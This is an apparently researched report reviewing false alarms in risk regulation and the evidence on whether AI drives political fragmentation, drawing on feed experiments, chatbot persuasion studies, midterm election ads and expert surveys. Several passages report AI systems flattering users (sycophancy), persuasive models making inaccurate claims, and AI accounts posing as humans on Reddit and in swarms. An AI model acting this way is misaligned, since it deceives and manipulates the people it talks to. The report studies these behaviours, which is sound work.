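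The result helps rebut claims that ozone depletion or acid rain was a hoax, but it depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine did not count because no government withdrew the vaccine. It was still a false alarm in the usual sense, since large studies found no link with autism, and it did harm because British parents had meanwhile left many children unvaccinated.

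Their standard of proof was also lopsided, because a case could remain open for decades for lack of evidence of safety, which is very hard to produce. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. Some of the 32 open cases have since weakened. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones were not associated with brain cancer. Critics may also question some of the 28 risks counted as real, such as the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, which food regulators generally consider safe. Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) similarly objected to the "questionable criteria" by which an earlier version of the review labelled highly uncertain risks as real.

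Of the 32 settled cases, 28 were real risks and four, or one in eight, were false alarms. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false raises the share to 15 in 43, about a third. That is probably too high, because those 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

The sample consists of accusations of false alarm, so these fractions mainly measure how reliable such accusations are, not how often warnings prove false. The sample leaves out warnings that everyone accepted and those that everyone forgot. For the same reason, the review cannot establish its broader conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with neglected dangers. To compare the two, somebody would have to list warnings as they were issued and follow up every one.

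### Fears about new media

Warnings about AI and division follow many earlier warnings about new media. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. She compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. The number of radios Americans owned had risen from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million by 1940. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes Preston's study and argues that people have reacted with much the same alarm to one technology after another, from novels in the eighteenth century to smartphones.

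Orben divides the cycle into four stages. The public starts to worry about a new technology. Politicians take up the worry, which may win them support, and ask scientists for an answer. The scientists treat the technology as entirely new, so they start again without a theory built on earlier research. Before they have finished, another technology arrives and attention moves to it.

An American task force concluded that violent television programmes were a major contributor to violence in society, although earlier research had found no rise in aggression. Some critics of television were hard to reassure with evidence. A 1989 editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned doctors against playing down television's effects merely because the literature lacked "straightforward, statistically validated research". Violent video games then caused similar alarm, but in 2019 Andrew Przybylski and Netta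 Weinstein surveyed about 1,000 British teenagers and found no link between playing such games and behaving aggressively.

A history of panics is made up of fears that now seem amusing, just as a history of disasters is made up of warnings that came true. The history of panics therefore doesn't show that fears about AI are equally silly. Orben herself complains that research is too slow to guide policy, which would be a serious problem if a new technology were harmful. A medium can also be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Preston was probably wrong about crime dramas, but half a century later presenters on Rwandan radio read out the names of people to kill.

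A more recent alarm concerned the elections of 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries holding national votes. In January, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather. That month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Many commentators expected convincing fakes to change the result of an election somewhere.

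The reviews published afterwards found much less than that. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London identified 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European elections, and found no evidence that such material had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election fakes from around the world. They found no intention to deceive in half of them; some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate a speech. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

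The forecast that fakes would decide elections in 2024 was therefore probably a false alarm. But the reviewers could rarely see private messages, and their failure to find an effect on a result does not prove that there was none. A campaign that shifted 0.2% of votes would be almost impossible to detect, though it would matter only in a very close race. The forecast also concerned only election results, and a society's members could slowly lose their shared sources of information without any change in who wins. The reviews describe the systems and campaigns of 2024, so they give little reason for confidence about later elections.

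Precautions may also have helped. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of leading American politicians in the month before the presidential election, though nobody knows how many of those images would have misled anyone.

### The year 2000 and successful prevention

When people prevent a disaster, the danger can look as if it never existed. This is the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the Year 2000 computer problem. To save memory, many programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. Engineers feared that banks, hospitals and power stations would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the money had been wasted on a panic.

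The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that if the Y2K bug had been as dangerous as experts claimed, those who had not prepared for it should have suffered. Italy, South Korea and Russia had done far less than the United States or Britain but had no more trouble. Many small businesses and schools that had made no preparations also had no serious problems.

The comparison is informative but imperfect, because countries that started late could install corrected software that American and British customers had already paid suppliers to develop, and many of these countries depended less on computers. There is also direct evidence that the fault was real. In the 1990s the tills at a Michigan grocer's crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000, and the owner sued the supplier. In Sheffield, an unrepaired hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January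 2000 and gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Engineers could also set the clock forward on a test system and see what failed.

It is likely that the year 2000 computer bug was a real danger to some important systems and that organisations overspent on others. Tests that set computer clocks forward are better evidence than the quiet New Year, because they compare what happens with and without the repair. Ozone depletion was similarly dismissed. By 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol, a book by American critics was presenting it as a needless scare, and ozone depletion is among Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases. Scientists could answer with measurements of chlorine in the stratosphere. If platforms changed their ranking systems and the country stayed united, they would have no such proof that the danger had been real.

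### When a warning is worth acting on

A decision can be right even if the danger never materialises. The usual rule is to act when the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss that action would avert, is greater than the cost of acting:

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If action costs 2 units and would avert a loss of 100, it is worth taking when the danger has more than a 2% chance of being real. Suppose a government receives 50 unrelated warnings, each with a 4% chance of being true, and acts on all of them. It spends 100 units and averts an expected loss of 200, so the policy is worthwhile. But on average only two of the 50 warnings will be true, and the other 48 will look like mistakes. There is a 13% chance (0.96 to the power of 50) that all 50 will look like mistakes. The opposition could then accurately list every wasted programme, but it would be wrong to conclude that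 the policy was bad.

L is the loss that action would avert, which is often much smaller than the whole loss. If the action works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4% and the advantage disappears.

False alarms also do harm that doesn't appear in a budget. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 American health controversies that began between 1948 and 1971. He was concerned that false alarms damage regulators' credibility and make them handle the next danger less well, as well as wasting money and causing needless fear. In the example, suppose each false alarm does 3 units of damage to trust. The expected cost of acting on a warning rises from 2 to 2 + 0.96 × 3, or 4.88, while the expected benefit is still 4. The government should then ignore warnings it would otherwise be right to heed.

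The swine flu campaign of 1976 illustrates the rule with real figures. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19, and one of them died. Officials believed that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States an estimated $3.9 billion, so if vaccination could avert half of such a loss, it was worth paying for if the probability of a pandemic was above about 7%. Given what officials believed, it was reasonable to estimate a higher probability than that.

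The epidemic never came. The government vaccinated about 40 million people, then stopped in December after reports of 107 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. Lawsuits and compensation roughly doubled the federal bill. Including those costs would have put the threshold at about 11%, which is still not absurdly high. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong, even in hindsight.

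A better criticism is that officials neglected a cheaper option. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The head of the government's disease centre and a few colleagues apparently dismissed the idea during a break, because distributing the vaccine would take too long. They may have been right, but the full committee never properly discussed the proposal. A National Academies report says that treating a risk as simply present or absent helps explain errors but seldom fits an actual problem. Governments can often act in stages and stop when the evidence changes.

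The rule is least reliable when the possible loss is enormous. Blum and Paté-Cornell used a more elaborate version to decide when an analyst in 1941 should have warned of an attack on Hawaii. Under their model, the analyst should have issued an alert on 2 December, five days before the attack, when the calculated probability was too small to show on their graph. This is because they assumed that an alert would do a hundred-thousandth as much harm as a successful attack. With that ratio, the simple rule would justify an alert at a probability of 0.001%. They admit that they based these values only on their own sense of history.

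Even on 6 December, the model puts the chance of an attack on Hawaii within a week at only 2.5%. A commander who thought an alert would cost 3% as much as an attack would have been right, on those numbers, to leave the fleet in harbour. The model also assumes that every alert costs the same, even if sailors have already sat through three false alarms. Anyone who describes a danger as the end of civilisation can use the same comparison to justify almost any precaution, unless the costs of the precaution are examined just as carefully.

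### Telling good warnings from bad

Acting on every warning above the threshold might still exhaust a government's money and patience, so a method for picking out the good ones would help. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy, a former diplomat, proposed one in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They studied seven disasters in which leaders had ignored an expert's warning, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crisis. From these they built a checklist called the Cassandra Coefficient, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed.

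The checklist covers the warning, the decision makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. A warning deserves more attention if, for example, nothing like the predicted event has happened before, no official is clearly responsible for it, the person giving it is a proven expert who relies on data, and the critics have a stake in being right. These are sensible questions, and the ones about decision makers fit the cases in this report, such as that of the American officials who left Yugoslavia to the Europeans.

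The method has the same defect as the cases it came from, because all seven experts were right. A trait helps to identify good warnings only if it is more common among people who prove right than among people who prove wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of correct warnings and 60% of mistaken ones come from experts with data. If 4% of all warnings are correct, learning that a warning comes from such an expert raises the chance that it is correct only to 5.3%. The 60% figure can't be estimated by studying only people who proved right. Several items on the list also describe why a warning might be ignored, and officials ignore bad warnings for the same reasons.

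Mazur's approach is better in this respect because he compared true warnings with false ones. He found that warnings from scientists working in a conventional way at an orthodox institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. However, his sample is small and old, and the pattern has exceptions in both directions. The vaccine scare began with a doctor at a London teaching hospital and a paper in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. Local activists were among the first to warn Facebook about Myanmar.

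Academics have made many of the arguments that AI could fragment societies, so those warnings would do fairly well on both tests. That is a reason to examine them, but it is weak evidence that they are true, because most describe how fragmentation could happen and few include any measurements.

### What acting on warnings about polarisation would cost

A false alarm about lead or CFCs would mainly have wasted money, but acting on a false alarm about polarisation could restrict what people may say. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, after people had begun to seriously debate whether the virus came from a laboratory accident. A law against divisive falsehoods would give similar decisions to a government, which has a stake in many political disputes. People whose posts were deleted might trust the authorities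 less, so the law could cause some of the fragmentation it was meant to prevent.

Warnings can also reduce trust. In experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned Americans about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning did not help people identify fakes, but it made them more likely to disbelieve real videos. Emma Hoes and colleagues reported in 2024 that common measures against misinformation, such as fact-checks and media literacy lessons, reduced belief in both false and true claims in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Such experiments measure immediate reactions, and the doubt may wear off. But if true news is much more common than fake news, even a small increase in general suspicion could do more harm than the fakes.

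These costs differ so much between remedies that a single threshold for acting on polarisation makes little sense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that letting users choose a feed in date order costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20 if the danger is real. The threshold is a 5% chance of danger. If a ban on false political claims costs 30, including the harm of silencing true claims, and would avert a loss of 40, the threshold is 75%. Somebody who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously fragmenting society should therefore support the choice of feed and oppose the ban.

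Research costs even less, and it can change the estimated probability that the other decisions depend on. It can also become an excuse for delay, as it did when the United States resumed selling leaded petrol in 1926 and did not carry out the recommended studies. A government could reduce that risk by deciding in advance which findings would lead it to act, and by when.

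## What AI has been shown to do to polarisation

How far a government should act on warnings that AI could divide people depends on how likely those warnings are to be true. Since 2020 researchers have tested several ways in which AI could divide people, and a few in which it could bring them together. Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation or views on policy, because researchers can ask about both in surveys. Few measure whether opposing camps still trust the same sources, which is harder to do.

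The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, field experiments and comparisons of whole societies. In a laboratory experiment, now usually an online survey, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes and ask their opinions before and after. In a field experiment, people use their own accounts much as usual while researchers change one thing, such as the order of posts. To study whole societies, researchers have to compare countries or decades, which also differ in many other ways.

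### Ranked feeds

The largest experiments on feeds took place during the US presidential election of 2020, when Facebook let academics change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. In a study of more than 20,000 people on each platform, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some users posts in date order instead of a ranked feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their feelings about the other party and their views on policy did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut what some Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and again found no measurable change in their political attitudes.

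Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted hostile posts instead in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in November 2025. The team recruited Americans who used X and identified as Democrats or Republicans, and asked them to install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model scored each political post from zero to eight, with a point for each hostile or antidemocratic attitude it expressed, such as contempt for the other party or support for violence against it. Posts with at least four points counted as hostile. Before the experiment changed the feeds, these posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw, or roughly 17 a day.

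In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment. After three days without changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. A week later, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs.

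Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to three years or more of change in how Americans feel about the other party. This comparison describes only the size of the shift, since nobody checked whether it lasted. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that two degrees might look small but was meaningful in this field. The estimates are imprecise, however. The 95% interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. A fluke is less likely because two separate experiments produced shifts of similar size in opposite directions.

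The researchers consider sorting a feed by date a crude intervention by comparison (Stanford University, 2025). A feed in date order still contains every angry post from the accounts a person follows, so the null results of 2020 do not show that such posts are harmless. Facebook had also introduced emergency measures around the election, which probably made its ordinary feed milder than usual.

The experiment on X shows that hostile posts make people feel colder towards the other side, but it does not show that ranking makes such posts more common. In the participants' feeds, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts overall got more than non-political ones. However, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in 2023, before the platform became X, and found that ranking favoured posts that were angry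 or hostile to the other side.

In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested the whole feed by assigning about 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a date-ordered feed for seven weeks. Neither switching to the ranked feed nor switching away from it significantly changed affective polarisation. People who switched from date order to the ranked feed did become more conservative on several issues, but those who switched the other way did not become less conservative. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. The 2020 experiments may have missed an effect for the same reason, since they took ranking away from people who had used it for years.

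The field evidence is strongest for feeds, one of the four possible routes to division. Changing how much hostility people see in their feeds can slightly change how much they dislike the other party, but switching ranking on or off has not been shown to do so. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant loss of engagement when they demoted hostile posts, so AI may be useful for reducing hostility in feeds as well.

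### Chatbots that persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade people on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual or using a larger model had smaller effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

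The result on tailoring matters because, in some accounts of fragmentation, AI tells every voter a different story. If tailoring adds little to persuasion, campaigns have less reason to use AI this way. But the evidence conflicts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than general ones.

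Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI and skilled people persuade others. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The debaters who took part had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, could prepare in advance, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

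| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It replied almost at once with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only 12 when the researchers limited its speed and message length. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

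AI could also change what people did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. AI's effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but nobody knows whether the effects of frequent conversations would add up.

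These experiments measure whether people change their minds, not whether a society divides. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) defines polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who initially lean one way and those who lean the other. Persuasion can widen that gap, narrow it or leave it the same. Suppose one camp rates its support for a policy at 30 and the other at 70. The shifts below are invented, but similar in size to the measured ones.

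| Who talks to whom | First camp | Second camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has talked to a chatbot | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| A chatbot argues for the policy and moves everyone 13 points | 43 | 83 | 40 |
| The same chatbot moves opponents 16 points and supporters 8 | 46 | 78 | 32 |
| Each camp has its own chatbot, which pushes it 13 points further out | 17 | 83 | 66 |

The persuasion experiments most closely resemble the cases where the gap stays the same or shrinks. Of the people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. In the fourth case, people choose a chatbot that argues for their own side, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the persuaders at random. If the shifts in the fourth case faded to 1.9 points, the gap would fall back to about 44.

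Political campaigns would also struggle to get 14 minutes of a voter's attention without paying for it. There is strong laboratory evidence that chatbots can persuade people, but no comparable evidence, from the laboratory or elsewhere, that this persuasion divides them.

### Fake accounts and synthetic content

Fake accounts could influence people without long conversations, by making an opinion look more common than it is. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warned about groups of AI agents that work together. Each agent would run its own social media account and keep a consistent personality. Together they could join online communities, adapt to responses and make it look as if many people agree. Older bots mostly repeat the same messages, which makes them easier to detect.

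The paper infers the danger from what AI systems can do and does not measure any effect on a society. It calls the ultimate impact "not predetermined". Some field evidence supports the claim that such accounts can pass as human. In 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. Their draft reported that the accounts were very persuasive and that no user had suspected them of being AI. The researchers dropped plans to publish it after users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, so other scientists have never properly reviewed the results.

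The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested a cruder use of AI, political ads. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 AI-generated ads. Campaigns spent more than $187 million on them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. According to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Many of the ads were obviously artificial, such as one that showed a Democratic candidate and his allies plotting inside a Trojan horse.

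The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* concludes that AI disinformation still does not disrupt elections and that voters are "quite discerning". The first conclusion is plausible, but the election is weak evidence for it, because polls had predicted a Democratic landslide and the losing candidates might have done worse without the ads. The second conflicts with the persuasion experiments, in which people hardly noticed inaccurate claims. People who can recognise a ridiculous video may still believe a plausible message. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), written after a meeting of researchers held days before the vote, says that fundamental questions about the effectiveness of AI remain.

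Foreign campaigns seem to have reached few people. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from one another. Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, used more than 50 fake accounts, 1,000 bots and 150,000 posts to target the American, Israeli and upcoming French elections. Some operations may still be undiscovered, and a successful swarm would be especially hard to find because it would look like ordinary users. But if failing to find swarms counted as evidence for them, no observation could show that the fear was exaggerated.

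An ad that wins no votes can also make people angrier with each other. Another video depicted a candidate laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Such a video might leave one camp more disgusted with the candidate and the other more disgusted with whoever made it. The election reviews did not measure this kind of anger.

The midterms also provide little evidence about trust. About 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that fakes allow people to dismiss real evidence as invented, and that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions. Such a loss would be closer to fragmentation than a change in votes would be. But both fakes and warnings about them can make people more suspicious, and the two effects can't be separated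 using evidence from the midterms.

### Assistants that agree with their users

Besides changing people's minds, an AI assistant could make them more certain of what they already believe. Developers train assistants partly on users' ratings, and users tend to like answers that agree with them. As a result, assistants tend to flatter users and confirm their views, which is called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too flattering.

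In three experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' political views more extreme and made them more certain of those views. Chatbots that challenged participants had the opposite effect, but people preferred the agreeable ones and considered them unbiased. The sycophantic chatbots' one-sided choice of facts appeared to explain the more extreme views, while their flattery mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

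This experiment comes closest, of those described here, to the invented case in which each camp has its own chatbot. But the researchers instructed the chatbots to agree, so an ordinary assistant might have less effect. They also measured the change immediately afterwards, and most of the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments had faded within ten months.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested an ordinary chatbot on a task unrelated to politics. Participants tried to discover the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers, and the chatbot gave them further examples. It behaved much like one the researchers had told to confirm users' guesses. Participants' confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A comparison group saw random examples of the true rule, some of which contradicted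 their guesses. A political discussion differs because it seldom has a single hidden answer, and most people already know arguments from the other side.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes when sycophancy could become a danger to society. Assistants would have to replace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement. Many people would have to use assistants that remember and adapt to them, and companies would have to benefit more from keeping users than from correcting them. Over many conversations, an assistant could then make its user's beliefs harder to change, without anyone else seeing what it had said.

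People have exaggerated a similar danger before. Many feared that algorithms would trap people in "filter bubbles" where they saw only opinions they already held. Later studies found that algorithms mattered little compared with other influences, and that people's online reading was less divided by politics than their face-to-face contacts. AI assistants might be different, since they can answer a user's particular doubts, but that has to be tested.

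*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an extreme outcome called atomisation, in which communities break up into pairs of one person and one AI assistant, each with its own standards of evidence. The paper says it is unclear how far its online examples reflect the wider world. Laboratory studies provide good early evidence that agreeable assistants can make people's politics more extreme, but no field experiment has established that ordinary use does so.

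### Experiments in which AI reduced disagreement

The same abilities can bring people closer together. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants explained their reasons to an AI model, which argued against the theory with facts that addressed those reasons. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. These experiments are more relevant to fragmentation than most persuasion studies because they concern what people think is true. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the effect depends partly on what the system's operators want.

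AI can also act as a mediator. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They tested it on small groups of people in Britain, in three steps:

1. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, and the system drafted a statement that it expected the whole group to support.
2. The participants criticised the draft.
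3. The system used their comments to write a new version.

In a study published in 2024, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The researchers also tried the system in an online citizens' assembly designed to resemble the British population.

AI may be able to reduce affective polarisation even when issue polarisation stays the same. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired supporters and opponents of gun control in an online chat. For some pairs, an AI suggested more considerate ways to phrase messages, which senders were free to ignore. These conversations improved and participants became more willing to respect opposing views, but their opinions on guns did not change.

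Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mention this work as a counterargument to their fears, but doubt that companies will build assistants that challenge people unless doing so is profitable. The experiments also included only people who had agreed to take part, and someone who despises the other party is less likely to sign up for a mediated conversation with its supporters. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) objects that an AI could produce a consensus without people learning anything from one another. People may not feel bound by an agreement they did not work out themselves.

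### Could AI make people too similar?

Another possibility is that AI will make people's ideas more alike. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes how people learn phrases and ideas from AI models, developers train new models on what those people write, and the range of ideas shrinks. It claims that such feedback already drives homogenisation, but says only that the feedback "may potentially lead to fragmentation". The paper's 30 authors, who include Kasirzadeh and several of the researchers who ran the persuasion experiments, are worried about AI, but even they treat fragmentation as a possibility and not as something researchers have observed.

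The evidence of homogenisation is moderate. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer of 61 effects from 19 studies, which found that using AI made people's work slightly more alike. The effect was stronger when the task left less room for different ideas. The paper also describes an analysis of real conversations with GPT models, in which the diversity of the conversations dropped suddenly after some new versions came out but rose in other periods. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) explains how each person can benefit while the group loses variety. For example, AI may help each writer produce a more original story while making the writers' stories more alike.

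Much of this research concerns creative work, so it does not prove that political opinions are converging. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side, and their own opinions moved towards the assistant's. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that AI could also influence which issues people think are important, because the topics assistants mention are easier to find than those they leave out.

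Some homogenisation could be good for a divided society. In the town with the river gauge, both camps might believe the same assistant when it told them the water was rising, so they would have a common source again. But if the assistant were wrong, both camps would make the same mistake, and neither might notice because the conversations are private. When a newspaper makes an error, its rivals can point it out in public.

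Homogenisation and fragmentation could also happen at the same time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that people might use the same language in public while their private beliefs become harder to change. They also cite evidence that models reflect their creators' ideology. If each camp chose an assistant that suited its politics, opinions within each camp could become more alike while the camps moved further apart. A study that measured only the diversity of individual opinions might find people becoming more similar and miss the division between the camps.

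### From individuals to societies

Like the comparison of Rwandan villages, an experiment on individuals misses any effect that reaches everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ranked feed makes each user one degree colder towards the other party. Suppose also that it rewards politicians for being angry, and that their speeches make everyone, including people who never use the platform, another five degrees colder. An experiment that changed the feed of a few users would find an effect of one degree, although the total effect on each user was six degrees.

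Experiments can also exaggerate effects. In most persuasion experiments, only one side argues. In a real campaign, both sides could use AI, and their efforts might partly cancel out. Voters would also have jobs, friends and other news to occupy them between conversations.

Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied affective polarisation in 12 wealthy democracies over about four decades. It rose most in the United States, rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in six. People in all 12 used the internet and many of the same platforms, so social media alone cannot explain the differences. It could still have made division worse in countries where parties or the media were already hostile.

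Those figures mostly cover the years before chatbots became common. A similar study of ChatGPT would be difficult because, after its release in November 2022, it became available in much of the world almost at once, leaving few comparable places without it. Italy blocked it for about four weeks in spring 2023, but that is very little time for a society's sources of information to change.

No study described here shows that AI has fragmented a whole society, and none rules it out. There is direct evidence that hostile feeds can make people feel colder toward the other party, that chatbots can persuade, and that agreeable chatbots can make views more extreme, but these effects are all either small or measured over a short time. The more alarming accounts assume that such effects build up over years and reach people who never took part in the studies. Testing those accounts would require following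 the same people for much longer and asking which sources members of both parties would believe, as well as how much they dislike the other party.

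## Who treats AI-driven fragmentation as a serious danger in 2026

No study has yet shown that AI is fragmenting a whole society, but surveys from 2025 and 2026 found widespread concern about AI-generated falsehoods and about political division. Far fewer people have said that AI could divide a society badly enough to cause a catastrophe. This difference is easy to miss in surveys, because someone who fears fake videos may tick the same box as someone who fears that their country will lose the ability to act together.

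### Specialists in AI risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

One of the 24 risks was "loss of consensus reality". The researchers defined it as personalised AI-generated misinformation that shuts people into filter bubbles, undermines their shared reality and weakens social cohesion and politics. This is close to AI-driven fragmentation but narrower, since it leaves out feeds that promote angry posts written by humans. Each expert could choose up to three risks that they were most concerned would cause harm in the next five years:

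| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so loss of consensus reality was picked more often than average. In a panel of this size, the five-point gap between it and weapons could easily be due to chance. The risk just above it in the table covers deliberate campaigns to manipulate the public. Between 22% and 44% of the experts picked that risk, loss of consensus reality, or both, depending on how many picked both.

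The experts rated severity separately. For each risk they claimed to know well, they divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The five most severe risks averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Loss of consensus reality was not among them, so it averaged at most 3.44, though it may have missed the top five by a tiny margin. The experts also considered a future in which governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. Even then, they gave five other risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and no risk less than 5%. Their estimate for loss of consensus reality was therefore between 5% and 10%.

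Those percentages depend on a very broad definition of catastrophe. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The scale also lists "global breakdown of truth and trust", with civil wars and an inability to discern facts as examples. An expert who expected people around the world to stop agreeing on facts, without anyone dying as a result, could therefore have recorded a catastrophe. Forecasters in tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths put the chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%. They were different people from the Delphi experts, so the definition may not explain the whole gap, but the Delphi figure of 5–10% is not an estimate of the chance that civilisation collapses.

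Experts could use the scale to rate a breakdown of trust as a disaster in its own right. But they rated each risk separately, so the survey had no good way to record the argument that distrust makes a pandemic or a war harder to handle.
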